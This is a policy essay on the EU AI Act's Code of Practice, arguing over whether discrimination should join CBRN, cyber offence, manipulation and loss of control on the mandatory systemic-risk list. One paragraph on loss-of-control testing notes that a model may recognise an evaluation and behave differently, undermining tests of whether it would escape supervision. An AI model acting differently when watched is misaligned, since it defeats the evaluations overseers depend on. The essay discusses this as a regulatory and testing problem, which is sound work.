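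Hugging Face worried mainly about the effect on small developers of open models. It argued that without an established scientific method for testing these three risks, nobody can prove that they have been careful enough. A large company can still produce a report that looks relevant, but a small team that relies on shared research cannot. Hugging Face did not ask the drafters to add discrimination to the mandatory list, so its comments lend little support to the rights groups' main demand.

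The biological study concerned the models of its time, and today's models are far more capable. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider cannot wait for scientific consensus before it considers a risk. Hugging Face complained that developers could decide what "harmful" manipulation meant, but the European Commission's text tied the term to the Commission's guidelines on manipulative practices that the Act bans. The objection about cost is stronger. The chairs expected the duty to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art models. Simpler procedures for small firms, which the draft allowed in principle, would reduce their costs without excusing other firms from considering the risks.

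### What a provider could leave undone

In the March draft, most later steps depended on which risks the provider had selected at the start. *Civil society's urgent warning* argued that this meant providers would choose among risks instead of searching for them.

The draft required systemic risk tiers only for the four mandatory risks, so risks left off the list did not need them. As an example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence, the European Commission's text described a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. For the four mandatory risks, signatories also had to use their best efforts to find numerical indicators of how close a model was to a tier, and to estimate when their models would reach any tier that depended on capabilities.

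CDT saw these tiers as red lines that could lead a company to withhold a dangerous model, and wanted them for risks to fundamental rights too. Without them, a signatory that selected discrimination as a risk to assess could describe the acceptable level in general terms. The AI Office would find it harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep bias "low" than a promise to keep a measured difference in rejection rates below a stated figure.

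External assessment had a similar gap. Under the March draft, independent assessors had to examine each systemic risk the provider had identified before the model could be released, with some exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe. As CDT noted, the draft did not require assessors to consider whether the provider had wrongly left a risk out. An assessor might therefore approve a company's handling of weapons risks without testing the model for bias.

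The drafters could reply that each signatory had to document its selection of risks in its report to the AI Office, which could question an omission. That is a real safeguard, but the AI Office would have to notice the omission without test results from the provider or an outside assessor. The public would often have even less information, because the March draft required signatories to publish their reports only where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

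Third, the joint letter's signatories expected providers to argue that they need not tell companies that build on their models about risks they had not selected. In CDT's example, providers had to document how they looked for bias in their training data but did not have to share this information with the makers of recruitment software.

Optional status is only partly to blame for this. Article 53 requires providers to inform these companies, regardless of which systemic risks a provider selects. The March draft also included a promise to share further information that these companies need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. A known bias against certain applicants is such a limitation. But a provider can only disclose what it has tested, and optional status gives it less reason to test.

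CDT also found it odd that a provider might have to report a serious case of discrimination after it happened without having had to look for the risk beforehand. Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. CDT thought it strange, too, that a code could neglect these rights when the Commission may write its own technical rules if official standards neglect them. Both points suggest that lawmakers wanted model providers to consider fundamental rights, but they don't prove that discrimination is a systemic risk, since an incident can be serious without being systemic.

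### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters named four sets of rules that they said were better suited to the risks they removed from the list. CDT examined each and concluded that none would reliably make the provider of a general-purpose model test it for harm to fundamental rights. Some of these laws support that conclusion much more strongly than others.

The AI Act's high-risk rules mainly bind companies that make AI systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, but they also bind organisations that use those systems. The rules do not cover the provider of the underlying model unless it also makes or uses such a system, and many products built on the model, such as an ordinary writing assistant, are not high-risk.

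CDT saw gaps even in the rules for high-risk systems. The risk-management duty covers only risks that the system's maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. CDT argued that this leaves out bias in the underlying model, because redesigning the system will probably not change the model. It also read the duty to examine training data for bias as covering the model's data only when the same company provides both the model and the system. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies to public bodies and some private ones, but not to most employers.

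CDT somewhat overstates the difficulty for system makers. Even without retraining the model, a company that makes recruitment software can compare several models, remove names from applications, adjust its instructions to the model and test the results for different groups. These steps reduce bias even when it comes from the model. They work less well for subtle bias, such as prejudice against a dialect, and every software company has to repeat work that the model's provider could have done once. The high-risk rules therefore cover the most serious uses reasonably well, but they put the burden on companies that know less about the model and have less control over it than its provider.

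**The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** binds organisations that process personal data. Of the four, it applies most directly to model providers. A company that trains a model on people's posts, photographs or records needs a legal basis for doing so, and may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment.

It is less certain whether the GDPR applies to a model after training. In a 2024 opinion, European data protection authorities decided that it does not apply to a model that is anonymous, and that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is. CDT argued that the Code could have turned the opinion's suggested safeguards into common practice. The reply is that specialist privacy regulators can already impose large fines, and a second set of rules could produce conflicting instructions. This is a fair reason to keep the Code's privacy measures short, but it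 does not extend to discrimination. When an employer uses a model to process job applications, the employer is normally responsible for that use of the data, and the model's provider has no general duty to test whether the model treats applicants equally.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, but only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model provider that runs no such service is exempt from this duty. If a company runs a very large platform and builds a model into it, the DSA may cover many of the same risks as Article 55. The DSA is also better suited than a model-level duty to harms that depend on how posts spread, but it can do little about a biased hiring tool that never appears on a platform.

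The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the weakest of the drafters' examples. Its purpose is fair competition, and it binds "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Some providers of general-purpose models are gatekeepers, but others are not. CDT found no duty in the DMA to assess fundamental rights. The law helps privacy a little by restricting how gatekeepers combine personal data from different services, but it does not require model providers to do anything about discrimination.

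The drafters' list gave only examples, and it omitted equality law, the most obvious one. EU equality directives already forbid employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion and age, whether or not they use AI. A rejected applicant can already bring a claim, but they must first suspect discrimination, and the claim is usually against the employer, who may know little about the model. CDT Europe warned in 2024 that it was unclear how these laws apply to general-purpose models. Equality law also offers a remedy after the harm, whereas Article 55 requires a provider to look for systemic risks in advance.

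The drafters were therefore right that other laws already address most of these harms. Their suggestion that those laws address them *better* is less convincing, because apart from the GDPR, those laws rarely apply to the company that trained the model.

### The postponed high-risk rules

The argument from other laws weakened when the AI Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

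For sixteen months, the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duty while the rules meant to address discrimination in hiring do not yet apply. During this time, a recruitment company can sell software built on a biased model without the risk management that the Act will later require, and the model's provider may have concluded that discrimination is not one of its systemic risks. The GDPR and equality law still apply.

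In July 2025, many of the same groups had warned Virkkunen that a delay would undermine the Act's accountability mechanisms. Over 50 organisations joined the warning, including BEUC and CDT Europe (Euronews, 2025).

The postponement does not affect the drafters' other reason, that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Defenders of the narrow list can also argue that lawmakers chose to give companies more time, and that the AI Office should not impose similar work through a voluntary code. But lawmakers postponed only the duties on systems and left those on models in place. The delay is a good reason to have signatories test for discrimination at least until December 2027. It is a weaker reason for a permanent change, because the gap should narrow once the high-risk rules apply.

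Xinhua's report on the Commission's July 2026 announcement also lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. This makes it harder to argue that the Commission regards rights as a matter for other laws only, although a news summary cannot settle what the law means.

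### The appeal to international practice

Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account. CDT called the March draft an outlier and pointed to international documents that include bias and privacy among the risks of advanced AI.

The closest comparison is the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that lawmakers took Recital 110 almost entirely from the code's first action. Co-author Laura Caroli worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The first action covers harmful bias and discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democratic values. This supports the view that lawmakers meant systemic risk to include societal harms.

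The Hiroshima code gives less support to treating societal and catastrophic risks equally than Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suggest. They say it requires companies to assess and mitigate risks such as discrimination, but in the passage they quote, organisations only "commit to devote attention to" them. A company can devote attention to discrimination without measuring it or setting a limit on it, and the conditional list in the March draft arguably required about as much as the code does.

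Critics also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the Code's working groups. *Civil society's urgent warning* quoted the 2025 edition, which counted biased outputs and privacy violations among harms that were "already well established". CDT added that the edition classed privacy and environmental risks as systemic. But the experts used "systemic" for the broad effects of AI spreading through society, and they classed bias as a malfunction. Their usage is therefore weak evidence of what the legal term means in the AI Act. CDT was also wrong that the March draft left out environmental risk altogether, since the drafters had listed it in the same appendix as discrimination.

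The 2026 edition, published in February, gives the critics less support. It concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the separate chapters on bias, privacy and the environment. Defenders of the narrow list can point out that the Code's drafters made a similar choice. However, the experts were deciding what their review should cover, and did not find that bias had become less harmful. Their selection also differs from the Code's four mandatory risks, because it includes fake intimate images, effects on jobs and threats to people's autonomy.

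## Arguments for the narrow mandatory list

Supporters of the short list argued that catastrophes are worse and harder to undo than other harms, that providers can test for some risks much better than others, and that evaluators and regulators have limited time. These arguments do not depend on discrimination being a minor problem. Companies also wanted to keep their costs down.

### What safety organisations and the chairs said

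Organisations that work on the safety of advanced AI disagreed about the list. By signing *Civil society's urgent warning* in March 2025, The Future Society and Pour Demain supported putting fundamental rights on the main list alongside the catastrophic hazards. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the working groups, took a stricter position in its *GPAI Code of Practice* of August 2025, arguing that no systemic risk is acceptable. It saw no more reason for a company to release a model able to "scale discrimination" than one that makes CBRN materials easier to develop. ALLAI also believed that the final Code no longer treated rights risks as secondary, but the Code still names four risks that every signatory must assess, and discrimination is not one of them.

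SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on risk management, was happier with the result. In *The EU Code of Practice*, its founder, Campos (2025), welcomed a fixed list because companies had been "cherry picking" which dangers to test for. This argument supports having a mandatory list, but it supports a longer one equally well.

It is harder to tell where the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, stand. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), published on the day the first draft appeared, reported how experts rated different ways of reducing systemic risks. Researchers from both organisations worked on the paper, but knowing which safeguards work does not settle which risks every provider must assess. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair for the safety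 chapter, though the chairs and vice-chairs worked as independent experts.

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) warned that an overly broad definition of systemic risk would burden the developers of even low-risk models. They still wanted the AI Office to add discrimination to the Code's list at the next review, due by 2027.

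In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs published a statement alongside the final safety chapter. In the statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that the "core component" of the legal definition of systemic risk is that the risk be specific to capabilities at the frontier. They asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duty applies only to such risks. They did not mention discrimination or argue that it matters less than other harms.

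In March the chairs had given a more practical reason. According to *Civil society’s urgent warning*, they said in their explainer for the third draft that they aimed to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They also named simplifying the Code as one of their main aims in the opening statement of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

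Miles Brundage and Dean Ball made the most detailed early case for a short list in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, a comment on the first draft from November 2024. Brundage had been head of policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, an American think tank. They advised the drafters that "less is more", because a long list risked spreading the attention of companies and regulators too thin. They would have kept five of the six risks in the first draft, leaving out discrimination without explaining why.

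### Severity and irreversibility

Supporters of the narrow list can argue that catastrophes deserve priority because they are generally harder to reverse than biased hiring. Checks before release are most valuable for harms that people cannot correct afterwards, so a provider short of time should check for those first.

Brundage and Ball wanted a very high bar of damage equivalent to more than $10 billion for any future addition to the list. The Act contains no such figure, and the bar would not necessarily exclude discrimination, because it is based on total damage. If biased hiring tools cost a million workers $10,000 each in lost pay, the total would reach $10 billion.

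Likelihood also matters, and CDT had objected that the safety risks in the first draft were theoretical. One reply is in the recitals of the final chapter, where signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle when scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. It would be reckless to wait for a successful biological attack before testing whether models make one easier. But precaution is also a reason to examine discrimination, because nobody yet knows what happens when a few models influence hiring across an entire economy.

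Irreversibility distinguishes catastrophic hazards from societal harms less clearly when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and keep a copy, so the company can neither withdraw a model that turns out to help attackers nor fix a bias in those copies.

Severity is a good reason to test for weapons uplift first and most thoroughly. It justifies leaving discrimination off the list only if testing for both would make the weapons tests worse. That is the dilution claim, and it needs its own evidence. Severity alone also can't explain the drafters' list, which includes harmful manipulation, even though much manipulation is gradual and far from catastrophic.

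### What a provider can see

A provider does not need to know its customers to learn a lot about how much its model could help someone make a weapon. In an uplift study, for example, it gives one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary internet access, then compares how well they perform a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. From the results, the provider learns something about what any user could do with the model.

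Discrimination in hiring depends largely on employers' choices, which the provider cannot see. An employer might instruct the model to favour applicants without career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers even if the model itself treated men and women alike. Testing the model alone would not reveal this.

Brundage and Ball asked that the list contain only risks a developer can reasonably observe before release. They doubted that a company could measure a model's effect on "society as a whole" or on "human agency". Their criterion is a good reason to exclude such vague entries but a much weaker reason to exclude discrimination, because a provider can give the model the same job application under different names, or in different dialects, and compare its assessments before release.

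*Civil society's urgent warning* replied that risks to rights arise in models as well as in the systems built on them, because those risks depend on how a company trains and fine-tunes a model. It also cited a list of hazards for general-purpose models from the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that identifying such hazards is practical.

Their argument is strongest for biased training data. If a model learned from text that associates certain names with crime, its provider can change the data or train the model further, and the improvement reaches every product that uses the new version. Companies that build on the model can only work around the association. But hiring tools can still be unfair after the provider removes this bias, because employers can add bias through their own instructions and data.

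In the recitals of the final chapter, on the Future of Life Institute's page, signatories recognise that when assessing a model they should consider the software into which others may integrate it, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. Recruitment is a foreseeable use of a language model, so a provider could test a handful of typical hiring set-ups without predicting what every employer will do.

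A provider may also know more about its customers than the argument assumes. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, questioned why the December draft excluded intentional misuse from the entry on discrimination. Large-scale illegal discrimination would break any platform's terms of use, and the same draft asked companies elsewhere for safeguards against misuse. When customers reach a model through the provider's own servers, the provider can set conditions and cut off those who break them. It has to prepare for malicious users when it assesses weapons risks, so it could reasonably prepare for some when it assesses discrimination.

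The argument about visibility therefore supports dividing the testing. The provider would test the model for bias in common uses and pass on the results, and the employer and the software company would test the finished product. Providers would have to do less than under a duty to guarantee fair hiring, but more than if each could decide for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

### Whether usable tests exist

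Brundage and Ball noted in 2024 that the major Western developers already tested for cyber offence and CBRN weapons, in line with promises made to the White House and at international AI summits. A code can build on this work. But if it requires a measurable limit where no accepted test exists, a company may choose a limit that its model will meet.

There are many tests for discrimination, but people disagree about what the right result is. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 are qualified in the first group but only 30 in the second. A model that makes no mistakes will select 50 from the first group and 30 from the second, so it will pass a test that compares error rates but fail one that compares selection rates. A provider has to choose between these measures before it can define a systemic risk tier, and the right choice may depend on the job and the country's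 law.

This difficulty is real, but the four mandatory risks also have serious measurement problems. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Even those tests appeared to lack validity, meaning they may not have measured the intended danger. CSET added that almost no company had defined what level of risk it would accept.

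Loss of control is the hardest of the four to test. Testers want to know how a model behaves when it could escape supervision, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Campos warned that this ability, known as situational awareness, could "drastically undermine the value of evaluations". Bias tests have a similar weakness, since a model may answer an obvious question about race more carefully than it sorts real applications. But it is easier to disguise a bias test as an ordinary batch of applications than to stage a convincing opportunity to escape.

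Thresholds are even less mature than tests. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), compared AI with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, and thought regulators would still find it difficult to set standard thresholds for all AI risks. Campos gave an example of an estimate that companies might produce under the Code, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that somebody misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos considered even so wide a range a valuable advance.

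Brundage and Ball proposed measuring each model by how much risk it adds beyond models already available. This spares a company from repeating work on a danger that everyone already faces. But small increases can accumulate. Ten successive models might each be only slightly more useful to an attacker than the last, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do without any AI model, would avoid this problem.

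If the maturity of tests decided which risks were mandatory, the list would probably include cyber offence and perhaps CBRN, but not loss of control. Defenders of the narrow list can instead justify including loss of control on grounds of severity and precaution. But they then accept that providers must sometimes assess a risk before good tests exist, so the lack of an agreed measure is not enough to justify excluding discrimination.

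A mandatory list can also lead to better tests. Campos expected the Code to make companies examine risks they had previously skipped and describe more concretely how harm could occur. The drafters could have used the list in the same way for discrimination. They could have required providers to run several bias tests and report the results, and set limits only after some years of comparable data. That would have avoided arbitrary thresholds without leaving the testing to each provider's judgement.

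### What a small regulator can enforce

The AI Office has to read every signatory's reports, question weak evidence and decide when to act. Few people have the expertise to do this because, as Campos put it, not many people know about frontier AI, and fewer still know how to manage its risks. An official who spends a month on a company's bias tests cannot spend that month on its safeguards against biological weapons. A short list also lets the AI Office compare companies on the same few questions and see which have done the least.

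However, the number of models may affect the workload more than the number of risks does. Suppose the AI Office examines each mandatory risk separately for each model. Ten models and four risks require 40 examinations, and adding discrimination raises the total to 50. If 100 models fall under the duty, the original four risks require 400. Examining discrimination thoroughly might take longer than examining the other risks because it covers many uses, languages and groups of people, but it would have to take far longer to add as much work as a tenfold increase in models.

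The chairs worried about this increase. In the statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the training threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give providers a quick way to show that a model does not belong in the class. They also asked for many more staff. According to Campos, they had publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26. These measures would reduce the AI Office's workload without removing any risk from the list.

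Different people might do the extra work. The AI Office could ask equality bodies and data protection authorities for help with discrimination, and they have little to contribute on nerve agents. Brundage similarly noted that external assessors tend to specialise in one or a few kinds of risk. A longer list would therefore need more coordination, but an hour spent on bias would not mean an hour less spent on biosecurity. The two kinds of work would still compete for the budget and for senior officials' attention.

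The argument from limited capacity is strongest for the first years of enforcement, when the AI Office is still hiring and has no earlier reports to compare new ones with. It supports starting with a few risks and adding others on a published timetable. The chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the Commission could add risks at those reviews.

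### Why companies wanted a short list

Companies shared some of these reasons but also wanted to limit their costs and know in advance what the AI Office would expect. Torchio and Goodgeri report that industry, particularly foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on both copyright and risk, and repeatedly threatened not to sign.

The systemic-risk duty may cost a large company little. A few weeks after the December draft appeared, Brundage estimated that most of its systemic-risk provisions would require at most one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. Discrimination was still mandatory in that draft, so the estimate weakens the claim that including discrimination made the list unaffordable. But Brundage assumed that a company was already taking reasonable steps against major risks under its voluntary commitments. According to Brundage and Ball, those commitments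 covered the five risks other than discrimination in the first draft, and a company with no programme for testing bias would have more to do.

Brundage made one exception to the estimate. An indicator in the December draft compared the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's abilities for tests at the highest risk tiers with the hours it spent on its largest non-safety project. The target was 75 per cent, and Brundage thought that meeting it would require a company to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work. The expense came from how intensively the drafters wanted companies to test, rather than from the number of risks, so removing discrimination from the list would have saved little.

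Brundage worried more about poorly targeted rules than about expensive ones. If employees see compliance as paperwork, they may take safety less seriously, and both companies and governments may neglect more urgent problems. The commercial and safety arguments agree on this point, since neither shareholders nor the public benefit from reports that nobody uses. This is a reason to avoid vague entries and duplicate documents, but not to exclude a well-designed bias test.

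Legal certainty is also a weaker argument for a short list than it first seems. A provider benefits from knowing which risks it must assess and what evidence will satisfy the AI Office. Under the third draft, a provider had to decide whether discrimination was specific to its model's advanced capabilities, and the AI Office could later disagree. A mandatory entry with defined tests would have cost more but been more predictable.

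Companies' interests diverge from the safety arguments when addressing the catastrophic hazards is itself expensive. Even after the drafters had removed discrimination from the mandatory risks, Hugging Face, concerned about small developers, called the mandatory risks in the third draft a "fundamental issue". It welcomed regular updates of the Code because they should allow companies to focus on more immediate concerns. People outside industry also disagreed about which hazards to include. ACM Europe TPC (2024), the European policy committee of a professional association for computing, asked the drafters to remove automated AI research from the first draft's systemic risks, while Brundage and Ball wanted to keep it.

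When the final Code appeared, AI Frontiers published Papadatos's finding that no company's voluntary framework comprehensively covered all four mandatory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. ALLAI was right that the Code formalised much of what companies already did, such as writing safety frameworks and reports on each model, but its list of risks went further than their own policies.

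Papadatos cites a letter in which 46 technology chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. The pause would have delayed the required tests for biological weapons as well as any work on discrimination.

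## What the final Code requires for each kind of risk

The Code's July 2025 safety chapter sets out one procedure for assessing systemic risks. Every signatory must apply it to CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must apply it to discrimination, privacy and other harms only if it first decides that they are systemic risks of its model. If it does, the requirements are nearly the same for both kinds of harm.

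*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by its chairs and vice-chairs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, and lists the risks in an appendix. It is one of three chapters on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### How a provider identifies a systemic risk

Measure 2.1 covers the identification of systemic risks. Providers don't need to analyse the four specified risks, listed in Appendix 1.4, at this stage. A provider that thinks its model would be useless to someone trying to poison people must still identify CBRN as a systemic risk, but can argue later that the risk is small.

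For all other risks, the provider first lists those that could stem from the model and be systemic. It works from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples there include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment, as well as sexual abuse imagery. The March draft listed these risks "for potential consideration", but under the July text signatories "will draw upon" them, so a provider is now expected to consider risks such as discrimination. It must also consider outside research, incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

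The provider then analyses the nature and sources of the risks it has listed. Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential characteristics", which are the conditions in the Act's definition. One is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The appendix also lists six "contributing characteristics". Two are that the risk grows with capability and that it grows with reach. The other four, such as irreversibility and asymmetric impact, are features the drafters had favoured since December.

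Samwald and colleagues do not say how many contributing characteristics a risk should have, or how much evidence a provider needs for an essential one. The word "essential" suggests that a risk lacking any of the three essential characteristics is excluded, however severe it is. The disputed "specific to" condition, which each provider applies to its own model, can therefore exclude discrimination at this step.

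Two of the chapter's recitals support including doubtful risks. Under one, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the other, on precaution, they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. A provider whose model is spreading quickly among recruiters should therefore consider how many will use it next year. The AI Office could cite these recitals if a provider carelessly concluded that discrimination was not a systemic risk, but they would help it less if the provider had reasoned carefully.

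The order of the steps is also a problem, because full model evaluations fall under Commitment 3, which applies only to risks the provider has already identified. A provider can therefore use published studies and what it knows about older models to decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, without testing the new model for bias or comparing it directly with the older ones.

### What follows once a provider has identified a risk

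Under Measure 2.2, the provider must write scenarios in which the risk leads to harm. It chooses their number and level of detail, as long as these are "appropriate". Commitment 3 then requires it to gather background information, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", even for CBRN risks.

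Evaluations must meet the same standard for every identified risk. Samwald and colleagues ask for valid and reproducible tests by people with relevant expertise, and suggest that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do. They must match the skill of likely attackers, which matters most for weapons risks, and the software in which customers are expected to use the model, which matters most for hiring. The provider may also survey or consult the public, including vulnerable groups, which is more useful for assessing discrimination than for assessing nerve-agent risks.

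Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each identified risk, with two exceptions. A provider may skip external evaluation if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk.

A provider can use a model released before the Code as its reference model if it knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must not create materially different risk scenarios. This exception is probably easier to use for discrimination than for weapons, because a more capable model will usually score higher on tests of biological skill but might show no more bias than its predecessor. Outsiders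 may never have tested that predecessor for bias.

A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk must therefore do a great deal of work, but it needs no further assessment if it rejects the risk, so it has a reason to reject borderline risks. The recital on proportionality weakens this incentive somewhat, because it lets signatories match the depth of their scrutiny to the size of the risk. Requiring lighter tests for risks that a provider listed but did not identify as systemic would have weakened it more.

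### How a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable

After providers identify risks, the only formal difference in how they must treat them is in Measure 4.1. For the four specified risks, a provider must define systemic risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. It can also include other factors, such as the model's propensities or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.

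For any other identified risk, tiers are the default, but the provider may use different criteria if tiers are "not suitable". This is stricter than the March draft, which required tiers only for the four specified risks. The provider itself decides whether tiers are suitable. For discrimination, it could plausibly argue that they are not, because a model's bias is a tendency and need not increase with its abilities. The Code does not expressly require the alternative criteria to be measurable. A provider that uses them also does not have to describe the safeguards needed at each tier or forecast when its future models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

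The provider must justify whichever criteria it uses and build in a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures in its safeguards. It then has to find that each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. Excellent protection against weapons misuse cannot make up for an unacceptable result on discrimination, or the reverse. Several risks that are each just within their limits might also be unacceptable together, although Samwald and colleagues let the provider decide how to combine them.

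Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision.

The rule against offsetting is only as strong as the limits providers choose. A company could set a demanding limit for weapons and a lenient one for bias, and meet both. It would have to explain to the AI Office why the lenient limit keeps the risk acceptable, but the Code gives no common figure against which the AI Office could check that explanation.

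### One model on two routes

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Alder, which falls under the systemic-risk duty. Customers will access it through the company's servers. Three hundred makers of recruitment software use Alder's predecessor and plan to switch.

**CBRN uplift.** The company must identify this risk. It writes a scenario in which a person with little training uses Alder for several weeks to produce a pathogen. It then runs an uplift study with a harmless laboratory task. Ten per cent of the volunteers succeed with only the internet, and 25 per cent succeed with a version of Alder that has no safeguards.

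The company defines three tiers by the success rate of people using the model: below 20 per cent, from 20 to 50 per cent, and above 50 per cent. Alder is in the middle tier, for which the company's plan requires filters on questions and answers about dangerous biology. External evaluators try to get past the filters and rarely succeed. After allowing a margin for attackers more skilled than the evaluators, the company finds the risk acceptable.

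The company used its own discretion to choose the scenario, the task, the boundaries between tiers, the safeguards and the margin. Another company could have put the top boundary at 20 per cent and withheld the same model, but both would have had to carry out the assessment.

**Discrimination in hiring.** The company includes hiring discrimination on its list because non-discrimination is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. In earlier tests, Alder's predecessor shortlisted equally qualified applicants 4 percentage points less often when they had names common in a minority group. The company expects Alder to do about the same.

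The risk could clearly spread through 300 products, and it grows with reach. It may also count as asymmetric, since one training decision can affect applicants everywhere. Whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities depends on whether the company compares harm per decision or total harm. Alder does no more harm per decision than the older model. But it can also interview applicants and rank them without a recruiter, so employers are likely to let it make many more decisions.

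If the company compares harm per decision, it rejects the risk and the assessment stops. It writes no scenario, runs no bias tests on Alder, hires no external evaluators and sets no limit.

If the company compares total harm, discrimination goes through the same procedure as CBRN. The company tests Alder in typical recruitment set-ups, using pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It decides that capability tiers are unsuitable and instead requires that the gap in shortlisting rates not exceed 2 percentage points in any of twenty occupations. Alder's gap is 3 points in four of them, so the result is unacceptable under the company's own criterion, regardless of Alder's success on the CBRN tests.

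The company could delay the release and retrain the model. It could also release Alder but ban its use in recruitment until retraining reduces the gap, since Measure 4.2 mentions usage restrictions. The ban would work fairly well because makers of recruitment software are identifiable businesses that sign contracts. A usage restriction would do little against a would-be poisoner, who can ignore the terms of use. A provider that looks for discrimination may therefore find it easier to control in this way than weapons misuse.

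### What the AI Office learns

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider has sent an interim report and the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. Measure 7.3 sets out what the report must include about risks.

Alder must report all relevant test results for its CBRN risk and explain how it modelled and estimated that risk with and without safeguards. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. It must also describe the safeguards, their limitations, and the access it gave to internal and external testers. If Alder identified discrimination as a risk, it must supply the same information about it.

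If the company rejected discrimination as a systemic risk, the AI Office receives much less information. The company must still describe how it identified risks of the types in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights. It must also explain its assumptions about how customers would use Alder and build it into their products, so a report that never mentioned 300 recruitment firms would be seriously incomplete. But Measure 7.3 does not expressly require a separate reason for each rejected risk. A short account of the process might satisfy the wording while giving officials little information about why the company rejected discrimination.

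Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and must give the AI Office evidence of them on request. But if the company had not tested Alder for bias, it would have no results to hand over, and officials would have to base their argument on research into other models.

A provider may also have to reconsider a rejection. Signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. A material change in how customers use the model is one of the chapter's examples of such grounds. For each update, the provider has to repeat the whole procedure, including identification, although it can reuse parts that are still appropriate. If the number of recruitment firms using Alder rose from 300 to 3,000, the company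 would have a strong reason to reconsider.

Following the procedure also does not prove that a provider has complied with the Act. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories who keep to the Code have a presumption of conformity, but according to the safety chapter's objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore still conclude that a signatory had wrongly left out a systemic risk.

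### Where fundamental rights return

Discrimination is not one of the specified risks, but rights appear in several other places in the chapter. Appendix 1.3 lists possible *sources* of systemic risk, which might give rise to such a risk alone or in combination. The capabilities it lists include those that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The propensities include discriminatory bias, as they did in March, and disregard for fundamental rights. Other entries cover the number of businesses and people using a model and the level of human oversight, both of which matter in recruitment.

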